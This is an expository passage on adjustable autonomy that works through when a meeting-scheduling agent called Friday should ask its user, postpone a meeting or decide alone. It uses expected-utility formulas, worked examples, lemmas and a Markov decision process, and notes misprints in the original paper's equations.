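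An agent could estimate P(t) from records of its user's behaviour. *Coordinate* (Horvitz and Koch, 2013) describes a service that learns to forecast people's presence and availability from data on several devices. But P(t) also depends on what other agents need from the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person serving many tasks, each with its own agent, and a central controller that chooses which waiting question the person answers. The delay for one question therefore depends on what else is in the queue. Scerri and colleagues treat each decision separately, though they acknowledge that handing a user many decisions lowers the chance of a prompt response to any of them.

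The **wait cost**, W(t), is the cost of having no decision by time t. Scerri and colleagues assume that it never falls, because a longer delay violates the coordination constraints more seriously and an answer can't give people back the time they have already lost. They also assume that it stops growing at a *deadline*. For example, once the colleagues have given up and gone home, another hour of delay wastes no more of their time.

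Between those limits, the curve can take many shapes. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013) describes three common ones for decisions in which delay does harm. With *urgency*, the harm grows with every moment of delay. With a *deadline*, the harm is negligible up to some point and then becomes large. With an *uncertain deadline*, the decision-maker knows only how likely that point is to fall at each time. (Scerri and colleagues instead use "deadline" for the point where the harm stops growing.) A meeting combines the deadline and urgency shapes, because a missing decision does little harm before three o'clock and more with every minute afterwards.

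Horvitz and Seiver also suggest how to obtain such a curve. They worked with trauma surgeons to assess directly how much a patient's prospects worsen with each delay in reaching a trauma centre, so they did not have to model every change in the patient's condition along the way. A designer could ask meeting attendees how bad it would be to wait five, ten or twenty minutes.

**Size and change cost.** A coordination change has a size v, which is how far it moves the team away from the deadline, and a change cost c. Scerri and colleagues assume that the team incurs c immediately and that the wait cost is then calculated as if it were v earlier. If Friday postpones a 3:00 meeting by 15 minutes at 3:00, the model treats the team as if it were 2:45, when nobody had begun to wait. This is a simplification, since a colleague may already have walked across campus, and they note that more complex models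 are possible.

### The cost of a late answer

Without a postponement, an answer at time t gives the team Q(t) − W(t). If the agent postpones at an earlier time s, the team has three costs to subtract from Q(t):

1. **Waiting before the postponement.** By time s the team has lost W(s), and moving the meeting doesn't recover it.
2. **Waiting after the postponement.** The clock goes back to s − v and has reached t − v when the answer arrives. The additional cost is W(t − v) − W(s − v).
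3. **The change itself.** The team pays c.

The utility of the answer is therefore

**Q(t) − W(s) − [W(t − v) − W(s − v)] − c.**

The running text of the original paper misprints this expression as −W(s − v) + W(t − v). Both signs are reversed, which would imply that a longer wait after a postponement makes the team better off. Equation 6, which gives the expected utility of a complete strategy with a postponement, has the correct signs and agrees with the derivation above.

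The formula needs no probabilities if the time of the answer is known. Suppose the wait cost is zero until three o'clock and then rises by 2 a minute, with the deadline too far off to matter. At three o'clock, Friday can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes at a change cost of 10.

| Minutes from 3:00 until the answer | Cost without a postponement | Cost with a postponement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
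| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 30 | 60 | 40 |

If the answer takes 20 minutes, the colleagues wait for all 20 without a postponement, at a cost of 40. With one, they wait only from 3:15 to 3:20, which costs 10, and the change costs another 10, so the postponement saves 20. If the answer takes three minutes, the postponement is a mistake, because it costs 10 and avoids a wait that would have cost 6. The two options cost the same if the answer takes five minutes. Beyond 15 minutes, the saving stays at 20, because a 15-minute postponement can remove at most 15 minutes of waiting. With the misprinted signs, the answer after 20 minutes would appear to cost nothing, and one after 30 minutes would appear to gain the team 20.

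The longer Friday waits to postpone the meeting, the less the postponement saves. If Friday waits until 3:05 to move the meeting to 3:15, the colleagues have already lost 10, and an answer at 3:20 costs 30 in total instead of 20. But if the user answers at 3:03, Friday avoids the change cost because it hasn't moved the meeting yet.

With a constant rate like this one, an agent could count the minutes of waiting that a postponement removes. When the cost rises at a changing rate, the agent also needs to know how long the team has already waited, as Horvitz and Seiver point out for medical emergencies. In their worked version, Scerri and colleagues use an exponential wait cost, W(t) = ωe^(ωt), where ω sets how fast it grows. They chose it because a long delay is much worse than a short one, and because it keeps the mathematics simple. Setting the clock back by v then multiplies all further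 waiting costs by e^(−ωv), up to the deadline. If ω is 0.1 per minute, a 15-minute postponement cuts them to 22% of what they would have been.

### Averaging over response times

Because it is uncertain when the user will answer, Friday averages over the possible times. It multiplies the utility of an answer at each moment by the probability of an answer at that moment, then adds up the results. The integral sign ∫ below represents this sum. The formula changes when control passes from one decision-maker to another or the meeting moves, so Friday calculates each segment of the strategy separately.

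Let QH and QA be the quality of the user's and the agent's decisions, T the time at which the agent takes control back, and N(T) the chance that the user has not answered by then. Time starts at 0, when the agent asks or decides, and the agent itself needs no time to decide. The four strategies then have these expected utilities:

- **A** (decide at once): QA(0) − W(0)
- **H** (ask and wait): ∫₀^∞ P(t) [QH(t) − W(t)] dt
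- **HA** (ask, then decide at T): ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [QH(t) − W(t)] dt + N(T) × [QA(T) − W(T)]
- **HDHA** (ask, postpone at s, keep waiting, then decide at T):
  - an answer before s: ∫₀ˢ P(t) [QH(t) − W(t)] dt
  - plus an answer between s and T: ∫ₛᵀ P(t) [QH(t) − W(s) − (W(t − v) − W(s − v)) − c] dt
  - plus no answer by T: N(T) × [QA(T) − W(s) − (W(T − v) − W(s − v)) − c]

HDHA is the HDA timetable from the first section, with the user's second chance to answer shown explicitly. Its formula includes the change cost only after s, because no postponement is needed if the user answers before then. It also uses the same P(t) before and after s, which assumes that the user answers no more slowly once she hears that the meeting has moved.

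Scerri and colleagues write N(T) as the probability that the user would have answered after T. This is correct only if the user always answers eventually. If she may never reply, N(T) should be 1 minus the probability of an answer by T, and H needs an extra term for cases where the team waits until the deadline and gets no decision.

Suppose Friday asks its user at three o'clock, and she takes 15 minutes to answer on average, with memoryless response times. As in the earlier example, her decision is worth 60 and Friday's is worth 30. The other costs are those in the table above. Under A, Friday decides immediately, for a utility of 30. Under H, the team gets 60 but waits 15 minutes on average, which subtracts 30 and leaves a utility of 30.

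If Friday takes control back at 3:05 under HA, the user has a 28% chance of answering by then. Those early answers are worth 55.3 on average after the deduction for waiting, so they contribute 15.7. In the other 72% of cases, Friday's decision is worth 30 minus 10 for the five-minute wait, which contributes 14.3. The total is again 30. The three strategies tie because, with these figures, each extra minute of waiting reduces the value by 2 but brings a 1-in-15 chance of a decision worth 30 more, which adds 2 on average. Any value above 30 must therefore come from the postponement.

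For HDHA, Friday moves the meeting to 3:15 at 3:05 and decides at 3:15 if it still has no answer.

| What happens | Chance | Average utility | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user answers by 3:05 | 28.3% | 55.3 | 15.7 |
| The user answers between 3:05 and 3:15 | 34.9% | 60 − 10 − 0 − 10 = 40 | 13.9 |
| Friday decides at 3:15 | 36.8% | 30 − 10 − 0 − 10 = 10 | 3.7 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **33.3** |

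The postponement adds 3.3 to the expected utility. If Friday postponed at three o'clock, as soon as it asks, the expected utility would rise to 39.0. Friday would incur the change cost every time instead of 72% of the time, but nobody would wait idly for the first five minutes. Timing can therefore matter as much as the sequence of letters. Similarly, Scerri and colleagues found that the expected utility of HA in their own version of the model depended as much on when the agent took back control as on how good the user's decision was.

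### Less waiting or a better decision

A postponement can benefit the team in two ways, and the difference shows up when HDHA is compared with two versions of HA.

Suppose that without a postponement, Friday would have waited until 3:15. The user has the same 63% chance of making the decision under either strategy, so postponing does not improve the decision. The benefit is less idle waiting, which lowers the expected wait cost by 10.5, from 19.0 to 8.5. Subtracting the expected change cost of 7.2 leaves a net gain of 3.3.

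Now suppose that Friday would otherwise have decided at 3:05. The postponement raises the chance from 28% to 63% that the user, who is the better decision-maker, will answer. Since the user's decision is worth 30 more than Friday's, this increase is worth 10.5. The postponement saves no waiting, because the colleagues would have had their answer at 3:05 anyway. After subtracting the same change cost, the net gain is again 3.3.

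Both figures measure the same postponement against different alternatives, so an agent shouldn't add them together. They match here only because the versions of HA tie. If the user's decision were worth 90 more than Friday's, instead of 30 more, the improvement over deciding at 3:05 would be 31.4 before the change cost, while the saving compared with waiting until 3:15 would still be 10.5.

The distinction also affects how to read Scerri and colleagues' test for adding a postponement to a strategy. They explain that a postponement buys time for a high-quality response, but their inequality compares only the expected wait cost with and without it, and so leaves out any improvement in the decision. This comparison is enough if the agent would take control back at the same time either way. If Friday added a postponement at 3:05 but still decided at 3:05, it would incur the change cost and gain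 nothing. Friday benefits only if it also moves its decision to 3:15, so a fair comparison has to let the agent choose its best times separately for each strategy.

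## When does postponing beat deciding at once or waiting?

Whether postponing is the better choice depends heavily on how quickly the user tends to reply. In the following example, which uses invented figures, only the user's average response time varies.

It is three o'clock, the user hasn't arrived, and Friday asks her whether she is coming. Her decision is worth 100 to the team and Friday's is worth 40. Waiting costs 2 a minute from three o'clock onwards, with no deadline. Friday can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes at a change cost of 10. The user's response time is memoryless with a mean of m minutes, so the chance that she is still silent after 15 minutes is q = e^(−15/m). Friday has four options:

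- **Decide now (A).** The team gets 40.
- **Ask and wait (H).** The user always makes the decision in the end, after m minutes on average. This is worth 100 − 2m.
- **Postpone, then decide (HDA).** If the user answers by 3:15, the team gets 100 − 10 = 90. If she doesn't, Friday decides and the team gets 40 − 10 = 30. The average is 90 − 60q.
- **Postpone, then wait (HD).** The user always makes the decision, which is worth 90 after the change cost. With probability q she is still silent at 3:15, and the team then waits another m minutes on average. This is worth 90 − 2mq.

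Friday gains nothing from mixed timings, such as waiting five minutes and then deciding alone. As in the previous section, waiting another minute is worthwhile if the chance of a better decision, here worth 60/m, outweighs the loss from the delay, here 2. That is true when m is below 30, whether the time is 3:00 or 3:05. Friday also gains nothing by waiting before a postponement, because a postponement that is worthwhile at 3:05 was equally worthwhile at 3:00, before anyone had lost five minutes.

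| Mean response time m (minutes) | Decide now | Ask and wait | Postpone, then decide | Postpone, then wait | Gain from postponing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | **90** | 87.0 | 89.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 61.7 | **71.1** | 11.1 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | **53.6** | **53.6** | 13.6 |
| 60 | 40 | −20 | **43.3** | −3.5 | 3.3 |
| 120 | **40** | −140 | 37.1 | −121.8 | −2.9 |

The last column compares the better of the two postponing strategies with the better of the other two. A mean response time of five minutes matches a user at her workstation. Friday then does slightly better by not postponing the meeting, since she will probably reply before the cost of waiting reaches 10. A mean of an hour matches a user with a Palm. Postponing then gives her a 22% chance to answer, just enough to justify the change cost, but Friday shouldn't wait for her beyond 3:15.

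### The range in which postponing pays

When m is below 30, the best alternative to postponing is to ask and wait. The gain from postponing is (90 − 2mq) − (100 − 2m) = 2m(1 − q) − 10, which is positive when m is above about 5.3. When m is above 30, the best alternative is to decide now. The gain is then (90 − 60q) − 40 = 50 − 60q, which is positive when q is below 5/6. Since q = e^(−15/m), m must be below 15/ln(6/5), or about 82. Postponing is therefore best when the user takes between about 5.3 and 82 minutes to answer on average. Its advantage is largest at 30 minutes, where waiting and deciding now are equally good.

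Postponing stops being the best choice at the lower limit because it saves too little waiting to cover its change cost, and at the upper limit because it gives too small a chance of getting the user's better decision. Changing one figure at a time shows how far each limit moves.

| Change to the example | Postponing pays when m is between |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 and 82 minutes |
| Waiting costs 10 a minute | 1 and 82 minutes |
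| Waiting costs 0.5 a minute | Never |
| The postponement costs 2 | 1 and about 440 minutes |
| The postponement costs 20 | 17 and 37 minutes |
| Friday's decision is worth 10 | 5.3 and 127 minutes |
| Friday's decision is worth 90 | Never |

The change cost matters most because it affects both limits. Scerri and colleagues estimate that change costs for meetings vary by about a factor of ten, as they do between the rows for 2 and 20. Moving an informal chat can be worthwhile even if the user usually takes hours to reply, but moving a full lecture is worthwhile only within a narrow range. In one "never" row, 15 minutes of waiting at 0.5 a minute loses only 7.5, which is less than the change cost of 10. In the other, Friday's decision is worth 90, so the user can improve on it by at most 10, and even a good chance of that doesn't justify a change cost of 10.

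#### When Friday doesn't know how long she will take

When Friday has only a rough idea of m, as is often the case, the safest strategy is to postpone and then decide at 3:15. This strategy falls short of the best of the four by at most 11, when m is 15 minutes. Deciding now can fall short by almost 60 if the user would have replied immediately, and the strategies that end in waiting have no limit on their losses. Scerri and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own version of the model, where the value of strategies with more steps fell less steeply as responses became slower and waiting became more harmful.

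Suppose the user is equally likely to be at her workstation, where she takes five minutes on average to reply, or out with her Palm, where she takes an hour. On average, deciding now is worth 40, asking and waiting 35, postponing and then waiting 43.0, and postponing and then deciding 65.1. Friday could also wait for a while and then decide without postponing, since continued silence suggests that the user is out. This is worth at most 57.3, with a wait of between 12 and 13 minutes. Postponing and then deciding therefore gains 7.8 over the best alternative without a postponement, which is more than it would gain if Friday knew which device she had.

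### Lemma 1: when to take control back

Scerri and colleagues set out three general results, which they call lemmas, to narrow down the strategies that an agent has to consider. The first concerns strategies that leave control with the user. Let s be such a strategy, and let sA be the same strategy with a final step in which the agent decides. Then sA is better than s if, at some time t before the deadline L,

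**∫ₜᴸ P(t′) W(t′) dt′ − W(t) > QH(t) − QA(t),**

and not otherwise. The left side is the further wait cost that the team can expect from time t if the agent never takes control back. The right side is the amount by which the user's decision is better than the agent's. For the inequality to work, P must be the distribution of response times given that the user has not answered by t, and the left side must also include the cost of waiting until the deadline if she answers after it or not at all.

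In the example, the further wait cost is 2m at every moment and the difference in quality is 60, so Friday should take control back if m is more than 30 minutes, the same dividing line as before. If the mean is 20 minutes, the further wait cost is 40 and control stays with the user. If the mean is an hour, the further wait cost is 120 and Friday should decide.

The lemma implies that if the wait cost doesn't accelerate and response times are memoryless, an agent that was right to hand over control should never take it back. Suppose m is 20 and Friday can't postpone the meeting. After an hour of silence, Friday should still wait, because it expects to lose only another 40 for a decision worth 60 more than its own. The team has already lost 120, which is more than the user's decision is worth, but Friday can't recover that loss by deciding now.

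This conclusion depends on both assumptions. Real colleagues become less patient over time, which raises the left side. Users who have been silent for three times their usual response time may be unable to reply, for example because they have lost their phone. Either is a reason to limit how long an agent waits.

Postponing a meeting also creates a point at which the wait cost suddenly rises. With a mean response time of an hour, Friday would never hand over the decision at three o'clock if it couldn't move the meeting. Once it has moved the meeting, the wait cost is zero until 3:15 and 2 a minute afterwards, so Friday first gives the user control and then takes it back.

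### Lemma 2: when to add a postponement

The second lemma starts with a strategy s that has no postponement and adds one to make s′. According to the lemma, s′ is better than s exactly when

**∫ P(t′) W(t′) dt′ − ∫ P(t′) W(t′ | D) dt′ > c.**

Here W(t′ | D) is the wait cost of an answer at time t′ if the agent has postponed the activity. The first integral is the expected wait cost without the postponement, the second is the expected wait cost with it, and c is the change cost.

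The lemma works well when the alternative is to ask and wait. At a mean of 20 minutes, postponing reduces the expected wait cost from 40 to 18.9. The saving of 21.1 exceeds the change cost of 10, so Friday should postpone, and the net gain of 11.1 matches the first table. At a mean of five minutes, postponing reduces the expected wait cost from 10 to 0.5. The saving of 9.5 is less than the change cost, so Friday should leave the meeting alone. The user always makes the decision under both strategies, so only the wait costs and the change cost differ.

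The lemma fails when the alternative is to decide now, because it leaves out any improvement in the decision. Deciding now has no wait cost to save, so the lemma would rule out postponing for every value of m. Yet at a mean of an hour, postponing and then deciding is worth 43.3, compared with 40 for deciding now. The gain of 3.3 comes entirely from the 22% chance of an answer, which is worth 0.22 × 60 ≈ 13.3, minus the change cost of 10.

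A strategy can also pass the lemma's test and still be a bad choice. At a mean of two hours, a postponement reduces the expected wait cost from 240 to 211.8. This saving of 28.2 exceeds the postponement's cost of 10, so adding the postponement improves on asking and waiting, but it raises the value only from −140 to −121.8. Deciding at once would have given Friday 40. The lemma compares a strategy only with a modified version of itself, so an agent still has to compare the result with the other strategies.

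Scerri and colleagues conclude from the lemma that a postponement helps most when the probability of a response is neither very low nor very high. A prompt user would have answered soon anyway, and a very slow one probably won't answer even with the extra time. The gains in the example follow this pattern, rising to 13.6 at 30 minutes and then falling. The saving in wait cost alone doesn't produce this pattern, because compared with asking and waiting, a postponement saves more as m increases, up to a limit of 30. The gain falls for slow users only because Friday can decide alone.

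Scerri and colleagues' formula for an exponential wait cost also appears to contain an error. It multiplies by minus the difference between the user's response rate and the growth rate of the wait cost, but the integral requires dividing by that difference. As printed, the formula gives a negative saving whenever the response rate exceeds the growth rate, although a postponement can't increase the wait cost in this model. The general conclusion about moderately responsive users is sound, but the printed formula isn't safe to copy into an agent's design.

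### Postponing again

If the user still hasn't answered at 3:15, Friday can postpone the meeting again. If response times are memoryless and the change cost is constant, it faces the same choice as at 3:00. The user is as likely to answer in the next 15 minutes as she was in the last 15, and her colleagues are again about to start waiting. The change cost of 10 from the first postponement can't be recovered, so it doesn't affect the choice. Therefore, if the first postponement was worthwhile, every later one is too.

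Let V be the value of postponing by 15 minutes each time the user fails to answer. Each round costs 10. It brings her decision with probability 1 − q and otherwise returns Friday to where it started, so

**V = −10 + 100(1 − q) + qV,** which gives **V = 100 − 10/(1 − q).**

At a mean of an hour, the user needs about 4.5 rounds on average. The expected change cost is 45.2 and V is 54.8, compared with 43.3 from postponing once and then deciding. At a mean of 20 minutes, V is 81.0, compared with 71.1. Postponing is still worthwhile only for means from 5.3 to 82 minutes, because repeating a postponement doesn't help if it isn't worth making once.

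The assumption of a constant change cost is hard to believe when a meeting is postponed many times. With a mean of an hour, about one meeting in ten would need ten or more postponements. One Friday agent moved a meeting almost 50 times, and a policy like that makes sense only if colleagues mind the last notice no more than the first.

#### One long postponement or several short ones

Suppose Friday can instead postpone the meeting once, by an hour, at a change cost of 20. If the user's mean response time is also an hour, she has a 63% chance of answering before the new start. After the change cost, her decision is worth 80 and Friday's is worth 20, so the average value is 80 − 60e^(−1) = 57.9. This is better than the 54.8 from repeating the short postponement indefinitely, even though Friday has to decide in 37% of cases.

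The two policies differ in how long they wait as well as how they divide the time, so a closer comparison gives Friday at most four short postponements before it decides at four o'clock. The user then has the same hour to answer as under the single long postponement, and the same 63% chance of answering. The policy with short postponements is worth 49.4, compared with 57.9 for the long one. The whole difference comes from the change cost, which averages 28.6 for the short postponements and is 20 for the long one. Scerri and colleagues give the same reason for preferring one large D to several small ones, such as DDDD.

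Short postponements have an advantage too, because the team makes the later ones only if it needs them. If the user answers at 3:10, Friday has incurred a penalty of 10 and the meeting can start at 3:15. Four short postponements would be better than an hour-long one if the penalty for the hour-long one were more than 28.6. The penalty of 20 must therefore include everything that colleagues lose by starting an hour late, even when the user replies after ten minutes and everyone could have met much sooner. That figure may be reasonable if colleagues can do other work in the meantime, but probably not if they have travelled to the meeting.

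### Lemma 3: no fixed number of postponements is always best

Attendees usually mind repeated postponements. Scerri and colleagues represent this with a function f(K), the change cost of the Kth postponement. Suppose f(K) is 10 for the first postponement and rises by 3 each time. Before subtracting f(K), the benefit of one more postponement is 2m(1 − q) if Friday would otherwise wait and 60(1 − q) if it would otherwise decide. For a given m, this benefit is the same every time, so Friday should keep postponing until f(K) exceeds it.

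| Mean response time m (minutes) | Benefit of each postponement | Postponements before Friday stops | If there is still no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 0 | Wait |
| 20 | 21.1 | 4 | Wait |
| 30 | 23.6 | 5 | Wait or decide |
| 60 | 13.3 | 2 | Decide |
| 120 | 7.1 | 0 | Decide |

These results illustrate the third lemma, which is that for any number K, some combination of wait cost (W), response times (P) and decision quality (Q) makes exactly K postponements the best choice. A fixed rule such as "postpone once, then decide" therefore won't suit every meeting. The lemma doesn't imply that complicated strategies are usually better, and in two of the five rows the best number of postponements is zero.

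Scerri and colleagues point out that, even at a constant change cost, later postponements become less useful when the wait cost accelerates, because the first postponement slows the acceleration and leaves less for the second to reduce. With the previous section's exponential wait cost, which grows at a rate of 0.1 per minute, one 15-minute postponement removes 78% of the further wait cost, and a second made at the same moment removes only another 17%. This applies only to postponements that an agent makes together. If Friday waits until the first has run out, the model's clock is back where it was just before that postponement, so the second is as useful as the first.

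#### When it is enough to look one step ahead

The rule in the table requires little calculation because Friday compares only the next postponement with stopping now. Mathematicians call this a *one-step look-ahead rule*. It could fail if a postponement that wasn't worthwhile on its own led to a worthwhile one later. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) restates a classic theorem that the rule is optimal for *monotone* problems, in which once stopping is at least as good as taking one more step, it remains so.

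*PROSE* (2026), a paper about how devices on an unreliable network choose partners for machine learning, provides a convenient way to recognise these problems. The expected improvement from each further step must never rise, and its expected cost must never fall. Friday's problem meets both conditions if the benefit of a postponement stays at 13.3 while the change cost rises from 10 to 13 to 16. The third postponement is the first whose cost exceeds its benefit, and all later ones are worse.

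The second condition can fail in practice. The first postponement may be the more disruptive one because it breaks up everybody's afternoon, while a further 15 minutes makes little difference. Suppose that m is an hour, the first postponement reduces the value by 14 and the second reduces it by 5. If Friday looked one step ahead, it would compare the loss of 14 with an expected gain of 13.3 and decide at once, for a value of 40. If it looked two steps ahead, it would also take into account the option of a second postponement, which has a smaller loss. Postponing up to twice and then deciding is worth 45.7.

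#### When silence suggests that no answer is coming

Repetition can also end because each failure makes success less likely. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* works this out for an agent that searches old records for a missing fact before it asks a person. The fact is in the records with probability p, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

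**pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].**

The chance that another search will find the fact falls with every failure, because each failure gives the agent more reason to think that the fact isn't there. After enough failures, another search is no longer worth making, even though it takes no more effort than the first.

The same formula applies when the user may never have seen Friday's question. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she has seen it and will answer in 20 minutes on average, and a 10% chance that she will never answer. Each 15-minute postponement corresponds to one search, with p = 0.9 and α = 1 − q = 0.53. If she stays silent, the chance that she will answer during the next postponement falls from 47% to 43%, 35%, 26% and then 16%. Her decision is worth 60 more than Friday's, so the expected benefit is 15.4 for a fourth postponement and 9.8 for a fifth. With a constant change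 cost of 10, Friday should postpone the meeting up to four times and then decide for itself. If it were certain that she had seen the question, Friday would keep postponing until she answered.

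## How does an agent plan delays as circumstances change?

A strategy such as HDA is a timetable. It ends early if the user answers, but Friday can't change it in response to anything else it learns. This works poorly for people who move around, because their response times change as they move.

The previous section's figures show how much value a timetable can lose. The user's decision is worth 100 and Friday's is worth 40. Each minute of waiting subtracts 2, and Friday can postpone the meeting once, by 15 minutes, which subtracts 10. At three o'clock the user is out with her Palm, on which she takes an hour on average to reply. There is an even chance that by 3:15 she will be back at her workstation, where she takes five minutes. Friday asks her for a decision and moves the meeting to 3:15. She has a 22% chance of answering before then, and if she doesn't, Friday needs a next step.

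| What Friday does at 3:15 if there is no answer | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Decide alone | 43.3 |
| Keep waiting | 39.4 |
| Wait about 12.5 more minutes, then decide | 56.7 |
| Wait if she is at her workstation, decide if she is still out | **62.7** |

The 12.5-minute limit gives the best fixed timetable here. The strategy in the last row does better because it depends on where she turns out to be, which a string of letters with time limits cannot express. Scerri and colleagues concluded from their own model that Friday would have to change strategy whenever its user changed location.

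They therefore replaced the timetable with a *policy*, which assigns an action to every state the agent might be in. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. To find the best policy, they modelled the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step.

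### A clock that can move back

In the simplest version, each state has three features: who controls the decision, what answer that person or agent has given, if any, and the time. Time advances in steps, and the process ends when an answer arrives or the deadline passes.

At each step, the agent can transfer control to someone, wait, or make a coordination change (D). If the agent decides alone, that counts as a transfer to itself. Waiting leaves control where it is. This can be sensible even before Friday has asked anyone, because a user may not know in the morning whether she will be on time for an afternoon meeting.

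In the table below, p is the chance that the person with control answers during the next step, W(k) is the wait cost up to step k, v is the size of a coordination change, and c is its cost.

| Action | Result | Chance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer or wait | An answer arrives, one step later | p | −[W(k+1) − W(k)] |
| Transfer or wait | No answer, one step later | 1 − p | −[W(k+1) − W(k)] |
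| D | Same person in control, no answer, clock moved back by v | 1 | −c |

Once someone answers, the agent also receives the decision quality of that answer. A delay (D) is treated as taking no time, so nobody can answer while it happens. As in the expected-utility model, a 15-minute postponement at 3:00 moves the clock back to 2:45, because time is measured by how close the team is to its deadline.

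The minus signs in the table are a correction. In the original reward table, Scerri and colleagues list the wait cost and the change cost without them, although their text describes both as costs the agent incurs. An agent that maximised the rewards as printed would keep colleagues waiting as long as it could and postpone at every opportunity.

The probability p needs the same correction as the first lemma. Scerri and colleagues set p to the area under the response-time curve, P(t), between one step and the next, which is right only for the first step after Friday asks. For later steps, Friday has to divide that area by the chance that the user hasn't replied yet. For a workstation user with a mean response time of five minutes who hasn't replied in the first two five-minute steps, the chance of a reply in the third is 63%, while the undivided area is 9%. Unless response times are memoryless,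 the state would also have to record how long ago Friday asked.

### One step of value iteration

*Value iteration* is a standard method for finding the best policy. It starts with a rough value for each state and then improves all the values in rounds, using the formula

**new V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × old V(s′)].**

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the sum is the average value of the states s′ that might follow. The rounds continue until the values stop changing. The policy then assigns each state the action that gave the maximum.

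Suppose the user is out and will stay out, with a mean response time of an hour, and Friday has already asked her. Each step lasts five minutes, so p is 0.08. Every state without an answer starts with a value of 40, which is what Friday gets by deciding immediately. In the first round, the options at three o'clock are:

- **Decide:** 40
- **Wait:** −10 + 0.08 × 100 + 0.92 × 40 = 34.8
- **Postpone by 15 minutes:** −10 + 40 = 30

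Deciding looks best and postponing looks worst because the value of 2:45 does not yet include the chance that an answer arrives later. Waiting has no penalty before the meeting starts, so the first round raises the value of 2:55 to 0.08 × 100 + 0.92 × 40 = 44.8. The second round uses that value to raise 2:50 to 49.2, and the third raises 2:45 to 53.3. In the fourth round, postponing at three o'clock is worth −10 + 53.3 = 43.3, which is more than deciding alone.

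This is the value that the previous section gave for postponing once and then deciding, but value iteration continues. A higher value at 3:00 raises the values before it, which makes postponing more attractive again. The values settle when 3:00 is worth 54.8, the earlier figure for postponing every 15 minutes until the user answers. The state doesn't record how often Friday has already moved the meeting, so this simple model can't penalize a later postponement more than the first.

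### What the team expects

To represent the effect on the team, Scerri and colleagues add to the state three descriptions of how the agent will carry out its role: what the team first expected, what it expects now, and what the agent itself expects. In their example, the team first expected to meet at 3:00 and now expects 3:15 because the user asked for a delay, but her agent believes she won't arrive until 3:30. Only a D changes what the team expects now. The state also includes the status of the joint activity.

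The reward in each state is a weighted sum of six terms.

| Term | Depends on | Represents |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an answer | Who answered, and when | Decision quality of the user |
| − λ₁f₁ | Gap between the team's first and current expectations | Change cost |
| − λ₂₁f₂₁ | Time without a decision | Wait cost |
| − λ₂₂f₂₂ | Gap between the team's current expectation and the agent's | Decision quality of the agent (cost of errors) |
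| + λ₃f₃ | Status of the activity | Success of the activity, which also counts towards the agent's decision quality |
| + λ₄f₄ | Action taken | Cost of asking |

The designer chooses the weights λ. The last term has a plus sign in the original equation even though Scerri and colleagues define it as a cost, so the designer has to enter it as a negative number.

Reducing one gap increases the other. In the example, both are 15 minutes. Moving the meeting to 3:30 closes the gap between the team's expectation and the agent's, but it doubles the meeting's distance from its original time. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 points for each minute away from the original time and 2 points for each minute by which the team's expectation turns out to be wrong. Leaving the meeting at 3:15 then gives a total penalty of 7.5 points if the user arrives at 3:15 and 37.5 if she arrives at 3:30. Moving it to 3:30 gives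 45 points if she arrives at 3:15 and 15 if she arrives at 3:30. The agent should move the meeting only if it puts the chance of a 3:30 arrival above 62.5%.

The same structure fits the auctions in which the Fridays chose a speaker. The team expects a good, willing speaker with enough time to prepare. The agent's expectation is its belief that it already has a good bid or will receive one in time. The status of the activity is mainly the quality of the best bid and its lead over the next one. This model has no D, so the team's expectation never changes. The agent can only keep the auction open, close it, or leave the choice to the human team leader.

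### The meeting model

Friday used a version of the team MDP with about 2,800 states for each meeting, mostly because it divided time very finely. It judged whether the user would be punctual from her location rather than from a stored arrival time, so if she was outside the department shortly before a meeting, it treated her as unlikely to be on time. The model also included the probability that she would move from one place to another in each interval, such as from her office to the meeting room, which let Friday plan for an upcoming change in her response time.

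The reward terms take these forms:

- The **change cost** depends on the number of attendees, the length of the delay, how long remains until the original start, and how often Friday has already moved the meeting. From the fourth postponement on, it is infinite.
- The **cost of lateness** replaces both the wait cost and the cost of the agent's errors, since in each case the harm is that people sit waiting. Friday calculates the likely lateness from the user's location and a model of her behaviour. If she is on time or early, the cost is zero.
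- The **value of the meeting** is one amount if it takes place without the user, a larger amount if she attends, and zero if it doesn't take place.
- The **cost of asking** depends on the device, and a message to a mobile phone costs more than a dialog box on a workstation.

Because only lateness counts, the only penalty for an unnecessarily long postponement is its change cost. In the example above, moving the meeting to 3:30 would carry a penalty of 15 whether the user arrived at 3:15 or 3:30, and Friday should move it if the chance of the later arrival were above 25%, rather than 62.5%. The change cost therefore has to be realistic, or an agent using this model will postpone too readily.

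An infinite cost acts as a ban because value iteration never selects an action that might incur it while any alternative exists. The ban limits Friday to three postponements of a meeting. With a constant change cost of 10 and a user who takes an hour to reply, three postponements followed by a decision are worth 47.8, compared with 54.8 for postponing indefinitely. The limit therefore lowers the value by 7 in this calculation, but it crudely accounts for colleagues' growing annoyance.

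Scerri and colleagues trace one path through a policy that the model produced for a certain kind of meeting. In the starting state, the policy assigns "ask", so Friday gives control to the user. In one of the states that can follow, it assigns "wait". If Friday then reaches a particular later state, the policy assigns "delay 15", and Friday postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without consulting anyone. This strategy is written HD. A single policy combines many strategies, and Friday did not choose HD in advance. If the user had answered or moved, Friday would have been in a different state with its own assigned action, and the strategy might have been H or HA.

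### When the state is too large or partly hidden

Friday planned each meeting separately. Planning two together, to allow for a user with two questions waiting, would have required a model with up to 2,800 × 2,800 states, or nearly eight million. The model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, in which several agents share one person, grows in the same way. A task with four units of work that don't depend on the missing fact and at most three searches has up to 60 states, but four such tasks together have about 13 million. The paper proposes solving single tasks and pairs exactly, then estimating the cost of the whole set from how much the tasks in each pair delay one another. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method's average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible.

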